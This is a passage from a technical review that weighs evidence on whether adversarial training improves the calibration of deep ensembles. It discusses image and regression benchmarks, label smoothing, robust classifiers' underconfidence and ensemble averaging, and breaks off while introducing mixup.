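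In a later experiment by Miyato and colleagues on fully labelled digits, a network trained adversarially misclassified 32 fewer images in 10,000 than one trained ordinarily, but only five fewer than one trained with perturbations in random directions.

A second difficulty is that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the better scores as a sign of good calibration, although NLL and the Brier score also improve when accuracy does. Suppose a digit classifier always gives its predicted label a probability of 0.985 and splits the rest evenly between the other nine labels. At an error rate of 1.5%, it is perfectly calibrated and has an NLL of 0.111. If the error rate drops to 1% and the probabilities stay the same, the NLL improves to 0.079, but the classifier is now slightly underconfident. The better scores in the digit experiment could therefore come from higher accuracy alone. Reporting ECE,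 or applying temperature scaling to every method before comparing them, would have helped to separate the effects of accuracy and calibration.

Digits are also unusually easy to classify. Most of the images are unambiguous, and even simple networks get nearly all of them right. The images are only 28 by 28 pixels, so by the square-root rule for linear units, an ε of 1% moves a logit only about half as far as on CIFAR-10. The default setting therefore has a mild effect on digits but could have a severe one on large photographs. The digit results are good evidence that the adversarial step can help, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, and the same paper found no clear benefit on photographs of house numbers or on its regression benchmarks.

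### Letters as unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested their digit networks on NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. Predictive entropy should be high on these images, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

As the number of members grew, the entropy of predictions on unfamiliar letters rose much faster for deep ensembles than for Monte Carlo dropout, whose entropy histogram still had a peak near zero. With adversarial training, the peak of the ensemble's histogram moved towards higher entropy slightly faster than without it. On familiar digits, the entropy of the ensembles stayed low.

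This supports the proponents' claim on a test that doesn't depend on accuracy, but only weakly, because the peak shows only the most common entropy values. If a method raised the entropy of most letters from 1.2 to 1.4 but left 5% of them at 0.05, the peak would move in the right direction while the confident mistakes remained. Those mistakes matter most to someone relying on the uncertainty. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is more informative because it measures the probability that a randomly chosen letter has higher entropy than a randomly chosen digit. It would also show whether a method had simply raised the entropy of letters and digits alike.

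The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I and some versions of J, which look like the digit 1. Smoothing does not address this kind of mistake. If a letter lies close to a training image of a 1, a smooth network should give it nearly the same confident prediction.

### Easily attacked photographs are badly calibrated

Evidence from photographs supports the argument more firmly, though it concerns the link between attacks and calibration more than adversarial training itself. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's confidence is least reliable on the images where it is easiest to fool.

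Qin and colleagues used ordinary networks with accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each unaltered test image, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to search for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would alter the predicted class. They then sorted the images by the size of this change and divided them into ten equal groups.

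Accuracy and confidence were both higher for images that an attack had to change more. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three datasets, and the gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack. ECE was close to zero for the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. One suggested explanation is that the larger training set reduces overfitting.

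Proponents would expect this correlation if steep predictions contributed to overconfidence, but the correlation does not establish that they do. An ambiguous photograph may lie close to a decision boundary and also be hard to classify, in which case smoothing the network around it would not necessarily correct the network's confidence.

Qin and colleagues also found that the predictions of independently trained networks varied most on the easily attacked images, so averaging changes predictions most on those images. This weakens the claim that adversarial training and averaging address separate problems, because both may correct much the same predictions.

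### Softening labels according to attackability

To make use of the link, Qin and colleagues developed Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS). Ordinary label smoothing replaces a label's target probability of 1 with a lower value and spreads the remainder over all K classes:

target = (1 − s) · original label + s/K.

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. AR-AdaLS chooses a separate s for each of ten groups of training images, sorted by how easily an attack changes their predicted class. After every pass through the training data, it updates the correct class's target q in each group r:

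q_r ← q_r − η · (confidence_r − accuracy_r).

Confidence and accuracy come from the matching group of held-out images, and η is a step size. If the network is 95% confident but 85% accurate on one group, a step size of 0.1 lowers that group's target from 1 to 0.99. The target keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy, and it rises again if the network becomes underconfident.

AR-AdaLS uses the attack only to rank the original images, usually by attacking a separate, ordinary network beforehand, and never trains on the attacked ones. Like the adversarial step, it restrains confidence on examples near a decision boundary, but it also checks the result against held-out accuracy. In the 2016 recipe, ε sets the strength of the smoothing, and nothing in the training loop checks whether the resulting confidence is right.

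On unaltered test images, AR-AdaLS reduced a single network's ECE from 2.49% to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.11% to 2.27% on CIFAR-100. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains on attacked images with less confident labels, had an ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, which is worse. The connection between attackability and calibration is therefore useful, but training on attacks did not exploit it well here.

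Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 18.2% to 14.0%. AR-AdaLS reached 14.2% with a ranking computed beforehand and 13.2% when it kept updating the ranking during training, which took much more computation.

Qin and colleagues also tested AR-AdaLS on unknown classes, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and test images from CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.885, compared with 0.832 for ordinary label smoothing. The two datasets contain similar small photographs, so this is a harder test than telling letters from digits.

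### Tuning the members or tuning the ensemble

The ensemble experiments are the most relevant to the 2016 recipe. Qin and colleagues combined AR-AdaLS with ensembles of five networks in two ways. In the first, they trained each network separately with its own softened labels and then averaged the predictions. In the second, they calculated confidence and accuracy from the averaged predictions during training and gave all five networks the same softened labels.

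They tested both versions on corrupted photographs, with 19 types of corruption for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, five networks | ImageNet, one network | ImageNet, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 16.7 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 10.1 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing without attackability | 9.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
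| AR-AdaLS, tuned for each network | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| AR-AdaLS, tuned for the ensemble | – | 4.4 | – | 4.0 |

Averaging five ordinary networks did about as well as AR-AdaLS in a single network on CIFAR-10 and considerably better on ImageNet. Applying AR-AdaLS to each member separately lowered the ensemble's ECE only from 6.5% to 5.5% on CIFAR-10, a smaller reduction than ordinary label smoothing gave, and raised it from 4.2% to 5.1% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the better calibrated the single networks were, the worse calibrated their ensemble was.

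A likely reason is that averaging can lower confidence. Suppose two members give cat a probability of 0.90, while a third gives dog 0.90 and cat 0.05. The members' average confidence is 0.90, but the ensemble's is 0.62. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. Averaging can therefore correct for overconfident members, but it can also make an ensemble underconfident if its members are already well calibrated.

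Tuning AR-AdaLS for the ensemble as a whole avoids this problem, and it gave the lowest ECE on both datasets. Compared with an ordinary ensemble, it reduced ECE by about a third on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues do not report how much ECE varied between repeated ensembles, so the ImageNet difference could be due to chance. Their main comparison also lacks an ensemble tuned as a whole without the attackability ranking, so some or all of the benefit may have come from joint tuning, which needs no attacks.

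These results support a qualified version of the proponents' case. Information about attacks can improve an ensemble if the adjustment accounts for averaging. The 2016 recipe trains each member separately and makes no such adjustment, so evidence that adversarial training improves a single network's calibration would not show that it improves an ensemble's.

### The flat-minima argument

A more recent argument offers a different reason to expect better calibration. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, propose that adversarial training leads to flatter minima: sets of weights around which the loss rises slowly in every direction. Their argument concerns a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each one. It has three steps:

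1. Training on attacked inputs leads to weights where the loss has low curvature.
2. Low curvature allows a wider distribution over the weights, because a weight can vary more without raising the loss much.
3. A wider distribution makes the logits more variable, which raises predictive entropy and reduces overconfidence.

The second step uses an approximation for the covariance of the weights:

Σ ≈ (H + λI)⁻¹,

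where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ reflects how narrow the distribution was before training. For a single weight with λ = 1, reducing the curvature from 9 to 3 raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.25.

Zhou and colleagues prove the third step for two classes. They use a standard approximation in which a logit with mean m and variance v gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a = m/√(1 + πv/8). If the mean is 3, raising the variance from 0 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.87 and raises the entropy from 0.19 to 0.39.

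They label the overall proposition informal and only sketch a proof. The first step is the weakest, because adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input, whereas H describes the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights. The two are related, since for any one image, a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the first layer's weights. But these weight changes cover only a few of the directions in which the weights can move, and the argument does not extend directly to later layers.

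Even if all three steps hold, they imply higher entropy, not necessarily better calibration. Lowering a predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.87 improves calibration if the network is right 87% of the time, but worsens it if the network is right 95% of the time. The argument also doesn't transfer easily to deep ensembles, because each member has one fixed set of weights rather than a distribution that a flatter minimum could widen.

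The experiments in the same paper also give the argument little support. Zhou and colleagues adapted SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, by giving it a Bayesian output stage. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on 23 others. Their own attacks alter colours and warp shapes, and are optimised partly to find places where uncertainty and error do not match. Training with these attacks reduced the average ECE from 0.123 to 0.117. Ordinary PGD training, which is much closer to the adversarial training step in deep ensembles, raised it to 0.130, slightly above the 0.126 with random noise.

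PGD training did not improve calibration, so either flatter minima are not enough to improve it or PGD training failed to flatten the loss. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of their attacks to sufficiently large changes in the image features that matter most for outlining objects. The improvement on unfamiliar datasets came with worse results on familiar images, where the share of image patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain fell from 86.9% to 81.6%.

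## The case that the ensemble makes adversarial training unnecessary

Much of the evidence against the adversarial step comes from the house-number and regression experiments in the paper that proposed it, by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They did not test the step on ImageNet, their largest dataset.

### House numbers

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained convolutional networks, with and without adversarial examples, on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers labelled with the digits 0 to 9. Adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added networks to the ensemble. They reported these results only as curves.

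"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" suggests that adversarial training might hardly move the boundaries between classes that are well separated, but leaves open whether this applies to SVHN. Well-separated classes could explain why the benefit was small, but not why it shrank as networks were added, because the classes are equally far apart for one network and for ten. The shrinking benefit suggests that averaging the networks' predictions already provided some of the smoothing that adversarial training adds.

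### How averaging can replace the smoothing

Averaging makes predictions less steep when the members' gradients point in different directions. To estimate by how much, split each member's gradient of the label's probability into a common part, shared by all members, and an individual part that depends on its random start. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of coordinates, so averaging shortens the individual part by a factor of √M. If the common part has length c and each individual part has length r, the ensemble's gradient has a length of about

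√(c² + r²/M).

For c = 3 and r = 4, the table shows how the steepness changes if adversarial training halves either part.

| Members | Ordinary training | Individual part halved | Common part halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 3.13 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.96 |

Halving the individual part reduces the steepness of a single network's prediction by 1.39, but the reduction is only 0.36 for an ensemble of five and 0.19 for an ensemble of ten. This resembles the SVHN result. Halving the common part reduces steepness more for an ensemble of five (1.16) than for a single network (0.73).

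Averaging therefore makes adversarial training redundant only if the networks are steep in different directions. Qin and colleagues found that separately trained networks vary most on easily attacked images, which suggests that a substantial part of the steepness there is specific to each network. However, attacks built on one network often fool others, so the shared part can't be negligible. Nobody measured the two parts in the SVHN experiment, so this is only a plausible explanation for the curves.

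### Seven regression datasets

The regression results are easier to judge because they include numbers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used small networks with one hidden layer to predict quantities such as house prices and the strength of concrete. They repeated most tests on 20 different train-test splits. The table gives the average test NLL for seven datasets.

| Dataset | One network, ordinary | One network, adversarial | Five networks, ordinary |
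|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (a simulated robot arm) | −1.11 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Averaging five networks improved NLL on six of the seven datasets. Adversarial training improved it on three, but by more than 0.01 only on Energy. The improvement there was 0.10, less than half the improvement from averaging and much smaller than the error bars of 0.40 and 0.28. A split-by-split comparison would have been more sensitive, since both methods were tested on the same splits, some harder than others, but the reported averages give little reason to expect a consistent benefit from adversarial training.

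Naval propulsion is the exception. Adversarial training did serious harm there, raising the NLL from −5.65 to −4.08. (NLL can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1.) This increase of 1.57 means that the adversarially trained network assigned the observed values a density almost five times lower, on geometric average. For a correctly calibrated Gaussian prediction with constant variance, the two NLLs correspond to standard deviations of 0.0009 and 0.0041.

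One possible cause is that attacked examples keep their original targets. If the true value changes by more than the network's usual error within the attack's reach, those targets are wrong, and the network must widen its variance to fit them. Even a small error in the target matters when a network can predict to within a thousandth. This explanation is an inference, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not discuss the Naval result separately. Naval is also unusual because ten networks trained on squared error alone did best there, with an NLL of −5.85, although such ensembles did very badly on most of the other datasets.

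The same table has no column for five adversarially trained networks because, according to its caption, their results were very similar to those of five ordinary networks, with overlapping error bars. This is hard to reconcile with the Naval figures. Averaging would have had to improve NLL from about −4.1 to around −5.6, but on the other six datasets it improved NLL by at most 0.23.

### From "sufficient" to "optional"

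The paper's claims for the adversarial step became weaker over successive versions. In December 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described ensembles and adversarial training as two modifications that were together "sufficient" for well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The final paper calls the adversarial step "optional" and "not strictly necessary in all cases". One version includes the claim of sufficiency, but in its main regression table "deep ensembles" means five networks trained without adversarial examples.

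The ensemble's reported NLL on Naval also changed, from −4.17 in December 2016 to −5.63 in a later version. The first figure is close to the −4.08 of a single adversarially trained network, and the second is close to the −5.65 of an ordinary one. The simplest explanation is that the earlier ensemble used adversarial training and the later one did not. This too is an inference, because other training settings may have changed between versions. If it is right, averaging did not correct the worse NLL caused by adversarial training on this dataset, and the caption's "very similar" is wrong for Naval.

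### What the same compute could buy

On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested only the effect of adding members, citing computational constraints. Going from one network to ten lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7% and NLL from 0.959 to 0.789. Adversarial training has to be compared with gains like these, because an FGSM step roughly doubles training compute. Training M networks adversarially therefore takes about as much compute as training 2M ordinary ones, so the adversarial step has to improve the ensemble more than the extra members would.

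| M | NLL with M ordinary members | NLL with 2M ordinary members | Improvement in NLL | Fall in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.867 | 0.092 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.818 | 0.049 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.033 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.024 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.020 | 0.43 |

For a single network, the adversarial step would have to improve NLL by more than 0.092 to be a better use of compute than extra members. With the recommended five members, an improvement of 0.020 would be enough. Extra members thus help less as the ensemble grows, but on SVHN the benefit of adversarial training shrank too. Without results from adversarially trained ImageNet ensembles, there is no way to tell which benefit shrinks faster.

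Extra members also increase the compute needed for every prediction, which adversarial training does not. Ovadia and colleagues note that an ensemble's compute and storage both grow in proportion to its size. They trained each ImageNet network for 90 epochs, or about 115 million forward and backward passes over single images. A forward and backward pass together take roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so after about 350 million predictions, an extra member has used as much compute for prediction as for training. A large photo service could reach that number quickly, but a hospital might never reach it.

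The case is also weaker for large models. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), a paper on alternatives to full ensembles that need less compute, points out that practitioners commonly download a large trained model and fine-tune it, and that training or running several such models can take too much compute. As a result, ensembles are often limited to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch. Someone who can run only one or two large networks has more reason to consider adversarial training, which adds no computation at prediction time.

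Another way to use the compute is to train a bigger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a larger single network could match the improvements from an ensemble. But on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues found that networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong corruption.

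### Ensembles on corrupted images

The original proposal presented the combination of ensembles and adversarial training as a defence against dataset shift. Ovadia and colleagues later tested ensembles of ten members under such shifts on a much larger scale. They give detailed training settings but describe no adversarial step, and ε is not among the settings they tuned. Lakshminarayanan worked on both papers, so one of the researchers who had proposed the combination was now recommending ensembles without adversarial training.

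The table gives the median results over all corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.120 | 12.7% | 2.912 | 10.2% |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.871 | 4.9% | 2.837 | 7.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.771 | 3.4% | 3.046 | 4.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 3.7% | 2.446 | 3.2% |

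The ensemble had the best NLL on both datasets and the best ECE on ImageNet. Its advantage in calibration was largest under strong corruption. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, a temperature-scaled network had an ECE of at least 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10, but five gave most of the benefit.

The ensembles also did best on news articles from unfamiliar categories and on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. But on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar DNA sequences, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the network's weights did better than the ensembles under strong shifts. On advertising clicks, the ensemble had the best median NLL, but its median ECE of 10.0% was slightly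 worse than a single network's 9.7%.

These results show that an ensemble can be fairly robust to corrupted images without adversarial training, but no ensemble in the comparison used it, so they can't show whether it would have added anything. Adversarial training had its clearest success on MNIST, but Ovadia and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on MNIST did not carry over to other datasets.

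### How the step dropped out of the definition

*NOMU* (2021), a paper on uncertainty in regression, omits adversarial training on the grounds that it quickly becomes less effective as the number of networks grows. That observation comes from the SVHN experiment, a classification task. The regression table would have supported the decision better, since it showed no significant benefit from adversarial training even for one network.

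Later work often omits adversarial training without comment. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), which concerns industrial images, defines a deep ensemble without it. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same kind of ensemble to separate real astronomical detections from false ones, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) uses it with neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations. However, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) still describes adversarial perturbations as part of the method.

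Researchers can drop a useful part of a method because it is inconvenient or because the shorter definition has become standard, so this change in usage is not evidence that adversarial training is useless. The engineering study's ensemble also has no variance output and estimates uncertainty only from the spread of its members' predictions, even though the original experiments showed that leaving out the variance can make an ensemble badly overconfident.

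A fair test of adversarial training compares ensembles with and without it on the same task. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, where both kinds of ensemble were baselines for a different training method. The regression tasks included 38 datasets of proteins binding to DNA. They chose the attack size by NLL on held-out data, from values that included 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. If the inputs have a range of 1, these values are five to twenty times the default, so the comparison tests strong smoothing more than the recommended setting.

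### The reply from attacked inputs

Proponents of adversarial training can reply that all these scores come from inputs that nobody has attacked. An ensemble might have excellent NLL on ordinary and blurred photographs and still give misleading confidence when someone alters the pixels to fool it.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) provides evidence for this. Its attack distorts a classifier's confidence while leaving the predicted labels unchanged, and the main measure is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On ImageNet, ordinary ensembles of three, five and ten networks had similar scores on clean images. When the attack could change each pixel value by 0.005, the ensembles' ranking error grew about eightfold. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better, and even three networks did better than one, so averaging helped somewhat,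 but far from enough.

The same study compared an ordinary network with one trained by AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. On clean images, the AdvProp network was worse on every measure, with an accuracy of 76.6% compared with 77.7%. Under a very small attack, made without access to the network, its ranking error rose from 73.4 to 77.9, while the ordinary network's rose from 69.1 to 78.8. Adversarial training therefore roughly halved the increase in ranking error and left the error slightly lower under attack, although NLL was still worse than the ordinary network's.

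These were single networks, as in much of the research on robust models. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also leaves out uncertainty about the model itself, because the many robust models available are single networks with fixed weights. Such evidence can't show how much protection adversarial training would still add once an ensemble averages its members' predictions.

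*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks that were each trained separately on adversarial examples. Each network alone classified about 62% of attacked images correctly, and combining eight of them improved this by less than three percentage points. The ensemble picked one member at random for each prediction instead of averaging all their predictions, so a deep ensemble might do somewhat better. Still, most of the protection came from training each network on adversarial examples, so someone who expects deliberate attacks should not count on extra members to replace that training.

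## The case that adversarial training makes ensembles underconfident

Adversarial training protects an ensemble against attacks but may make it underconfident on ordinary inputs. The training makes each network's predictions at neighbouring inputs more similar. Where the true probabilities at those inputs differ, this leaves the network less confident than it should be, and averaging several such networks lowers confidence further.

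### Two nearby sites with different true probabilities

Suppose two sites in the input space, A and B, lie within ε of each other and have the same number of training photographs. At A, 90% of the photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, while at B the proportions are reversed. A classifier that outputs a cat probability of 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest possible NLL.

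Now add an attack that can leave a photograph at its own site or move it to the other one, whichever gives the higher loss. Let p be the cat probability at A, so that by symmetry the cat probability at B is 1 − p. As long as p is above 0.5, the attack moves every cat from A to B, where the label "cat" has a probability of only 1 − p. It leaves the dogs at A in place, because their label already has a probability of 1 − p there. Every attacked photograph therefore has a loss of −log(1 − p). With a weight of 1 on the clean loss and λ on the adversarial loss, the average training loss is

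L(p) = −0.9 log p − (0.1 + λ) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.9/(1 + λ). This value falls to 0.5 at λ = 0.8 and goes no lower, because below 0.5 the attack would move photographs in the opposite direction.

| Weight λ | Best prediction at A | NLL on clean photographs | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.398 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.30 |
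| 0.8 or more | 0.50 | 0.693 | (tie between cat and dog) |

At λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the classifier still labels 90% of the photographs correctly, so the only harm is underconfidence. The training loop of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gives the two losses equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1. With an attack this effective, equal weighting would entirely remove the difference between the two sites.

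The objective is therefore not a proper scoring rule here. At λ = 1, the loss per photograph is 2.63 for outputting the true probabilities but only 1.39 for outputting 0.5 everywhere. Setting α = 0 leaves only the adversarial term, whose optimum in this example is 0.5 at both sites. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mistakenly call this setting proper in their 2016 draft.

The bias arises only if the true probabilities change within the attack's reach. If 90% of the photographs showed cats at both sites, a prediction of 0.9 at both would be best for every λ. At the default ε of 1%, two photographs within reach of each other look almost identical and should rarely get very different predictions. The bias is more likely in tabular data. In the earlier table of patients, the default ε shifts ages by 0.7 years, enough to move a patient across the starting age for a screening programme.

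### Calibration of robust networks

The best evidence of underconfidence in trained networks comes from *RobustBench*, a public collection of image classifiers built to resist attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) measured the ECE of many of these classifiers on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, using 15 confidence bins, and then searched for the temperature that minimised each classifier's ECE. A best temperature below one means that a classifier was underconfident, because temperatures below one raise confidence. For example, T = 0.5 changes the distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07, 0.02.

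Most classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, about 3% of the range, were clearly underconfident. Their average ECE was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinarily trained network. The only overconfident classifiers in this comparison were the ordinary network and one trained to maximise the distance between inputs and the decision boundary rather than to withstand attacks of a fixed size. Temperature scaling closed much, but not all, of the gap in ECE.

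A plausible explanation is that smoothness ties a network's confidence on clean images to its accuracy on attacked ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD was still much less accurate under attack than on clean images. Training on attacked images pushes the network's confidence toward this lower accuracy. If its predictions change little between an attacked image and the original, it will be underconfident on the original. This can happen even with unambiguous photographs if the network cannot resist all the attacks it trains on.

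The largest ECE in the comparison, 70%, probably has another cause. That classifier normalises its features and the weights of its last layer, which limits the size of its logits. If the comparison covered all 39 classifiers of this type in the collection, leaving this one out would lower the average ECE only from 21% to about 20%.

The results are slightly better for networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length. Most of those that Croce and colleagues tested were underconfident and had a higher ECE than the ordinary network, both before and after temperature scaling. Their main text mentions that such networks can be better calibrated than ordinary ones, but the detailed results include only two exceptions. One had a lower ECE before scaling (1.41% compared with 3.71%), and another had a slightly lower ECE after it (1.00% compared with 1.11%).

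These networks may be the closer match to the 2016 recipe, because their attacks have a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. That is close to the length of a 1% FGSM step on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55, while a step of 8/255 has a length of 1.74. But an attack that can concentrate its change on the most sensitive pixels does more damage than an FGSM step of the same length. The networks in the collection also mostly come from variants of PGD training, which is stronger than one-step training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The figures therefore show that strong adversarial training often causes underconfidence, but they give only an upper range for what the mild default might do.

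### Less overconfident or better calibrated?

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, report what sounds like the opposite result. They compared each of 71 robust classifiers from the same benchmark with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained the ordinary networks themselves. The robust classifiers were less confident in general and much less confident when they were wrong.

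The apparent conflict comes from what they measure. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence on the predictions it gets wrong, and underconfidence as the average of one minus its confidence on those it gets right. Any method that lowers every confidence therefore reduces overconfidence. The three animal classifiers in the earlier table each have the same confidence on every photograph. The calibrated one has an overconfidence of 0.90, the overconfident one 0.99 and the underconfident one 0.60. The underconfident classifier gets the best overconfidence score, although its ECE is by far the worst.

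Grabinski and colleagues draw this distinction in places, concluding that robust models are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. The two benchmark analyses agree that adversarial training lowers confidence but differ on whether this brings confidence closer to accuracy.

Their ECE figures are hard to use on that question. They report an average ECE on clean images of 0.19 for robust CIFAR-10 models, close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found, but 0.67 for ordinary models, where Croce and colleagues measured 4%. Most of the ordinary models were about 95% accurate. If a model is overconfident at every level, its standard ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed 0.05 at 95% accuracy. The 0.67 must therefore come from a different version of the measure or from an error, so it cannot show that the robust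 models were better calibrated.

On ImageNet, the ordinary networks again had the highest ECE. This is weak evidence against the underconfidence view because it comes from five robust networks and uses the same questionable measure. The robust networks also classified fewer clean images correctly, 52.5% to 68.4% compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network.

AUROC can measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, regardless of the overall level of confidence. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.896 for an ordinary 18-layer network and 0.852 for a robust one with the same architecture. For a wider architecture, it was 0.933 and 0.885. The robust networks had the higher AUROC under PGD, but on clean images adversarial training made confidence slightly less informative as well as lower. Temperature scaling would do little to fix this, because it mainly moves all confidences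 up or down together.

The pairs do not completely isolate adversarial training, because some of the robust classifiers used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts did not get, and a few used modified architectures. Architecture alone can greatly affect confidence. Two designs, the network with normalised features and an ensemble of three separately pretrained networks, were far less confident than the rest whether or not their training included attacks.

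The second design is the closest in these comparisons to an ensemble of adversarially trained members. It was underconfident in its correct predictions, as critics of the 2016 recipe would expect, but so was the version without adversarial training. This suggests that the underconfidence came from combining the networks rather than from adversarial training.

### Averaging lowers confidence again

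An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, because no member gives the ensemble's label a higher probability than it gives its own top label. The ensemble's confidence equals the members' average only if every member has the same top label.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, use this inequality to show that calibrated members need not produce a calibrated ensemble. The argument takes one line when applied to averages over a whole test set:

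ensemble confidence ≤ average member confidence = average member accuracy < ensemble accuracy.

The equality holds because the members are calibrated, and the last step holds whenever averaging improves accuracy. The ensemble is then underconfident by at least its gain in accuracy. An ensemble of calibrated members can be calibrated only if it is no more accurate than its members are on average, but greater accuracy is much of the reason to build an ensemble. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales confirmed that averaging calibrated networks produced an underconfident ensemble. They recommend calibrating the ensemble's final prediction instead of the individual members.

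The same reasoning shows what happens to members that are not calibrated. Let u be the members' average accuracy minus their average confidence, a the accuracy gained by averaging, and c the confidence lost through disagreement. The ensemble's accuracy then exceeds its confidence by

u + a + c.

Both a and c are normally zero or positive, so averaging pushes every ensemble towards underconfidence. The table assumes that members have an accuracy of 0.90, with a = 0.02 and c = 0.04.

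| Members | Member confidence | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Underconfident | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and averaging their predictions happens to correct this by lowering confidence, which helps explain why ordinary deep ensembles are so well calibrated. If adversarial training has already removed the overconfidence, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident. This is the most serious objection to the 2016 recipe, because it applies even if adversarial training leaves each member perfectly calibrated.

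The argument determines the direction of the effect but not its size. If adversarially trained members agree more often than ordinary ones, both a and c shrink, and the ensemble loses less confidence but gains less accuracy.

### What mixup did to ensembles

A well-documented case of such double correction involves a different training method. Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportions:

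x̃ = t·xᵢ + (1 − t)·xⱼ, ỹ = t·yᵢ + (1 − t)·yⱼ,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. If t = 0.7, a cat blended with a dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Mixup makes single networks less overconfident, and it was natural to expect that it would help ensembles as well.

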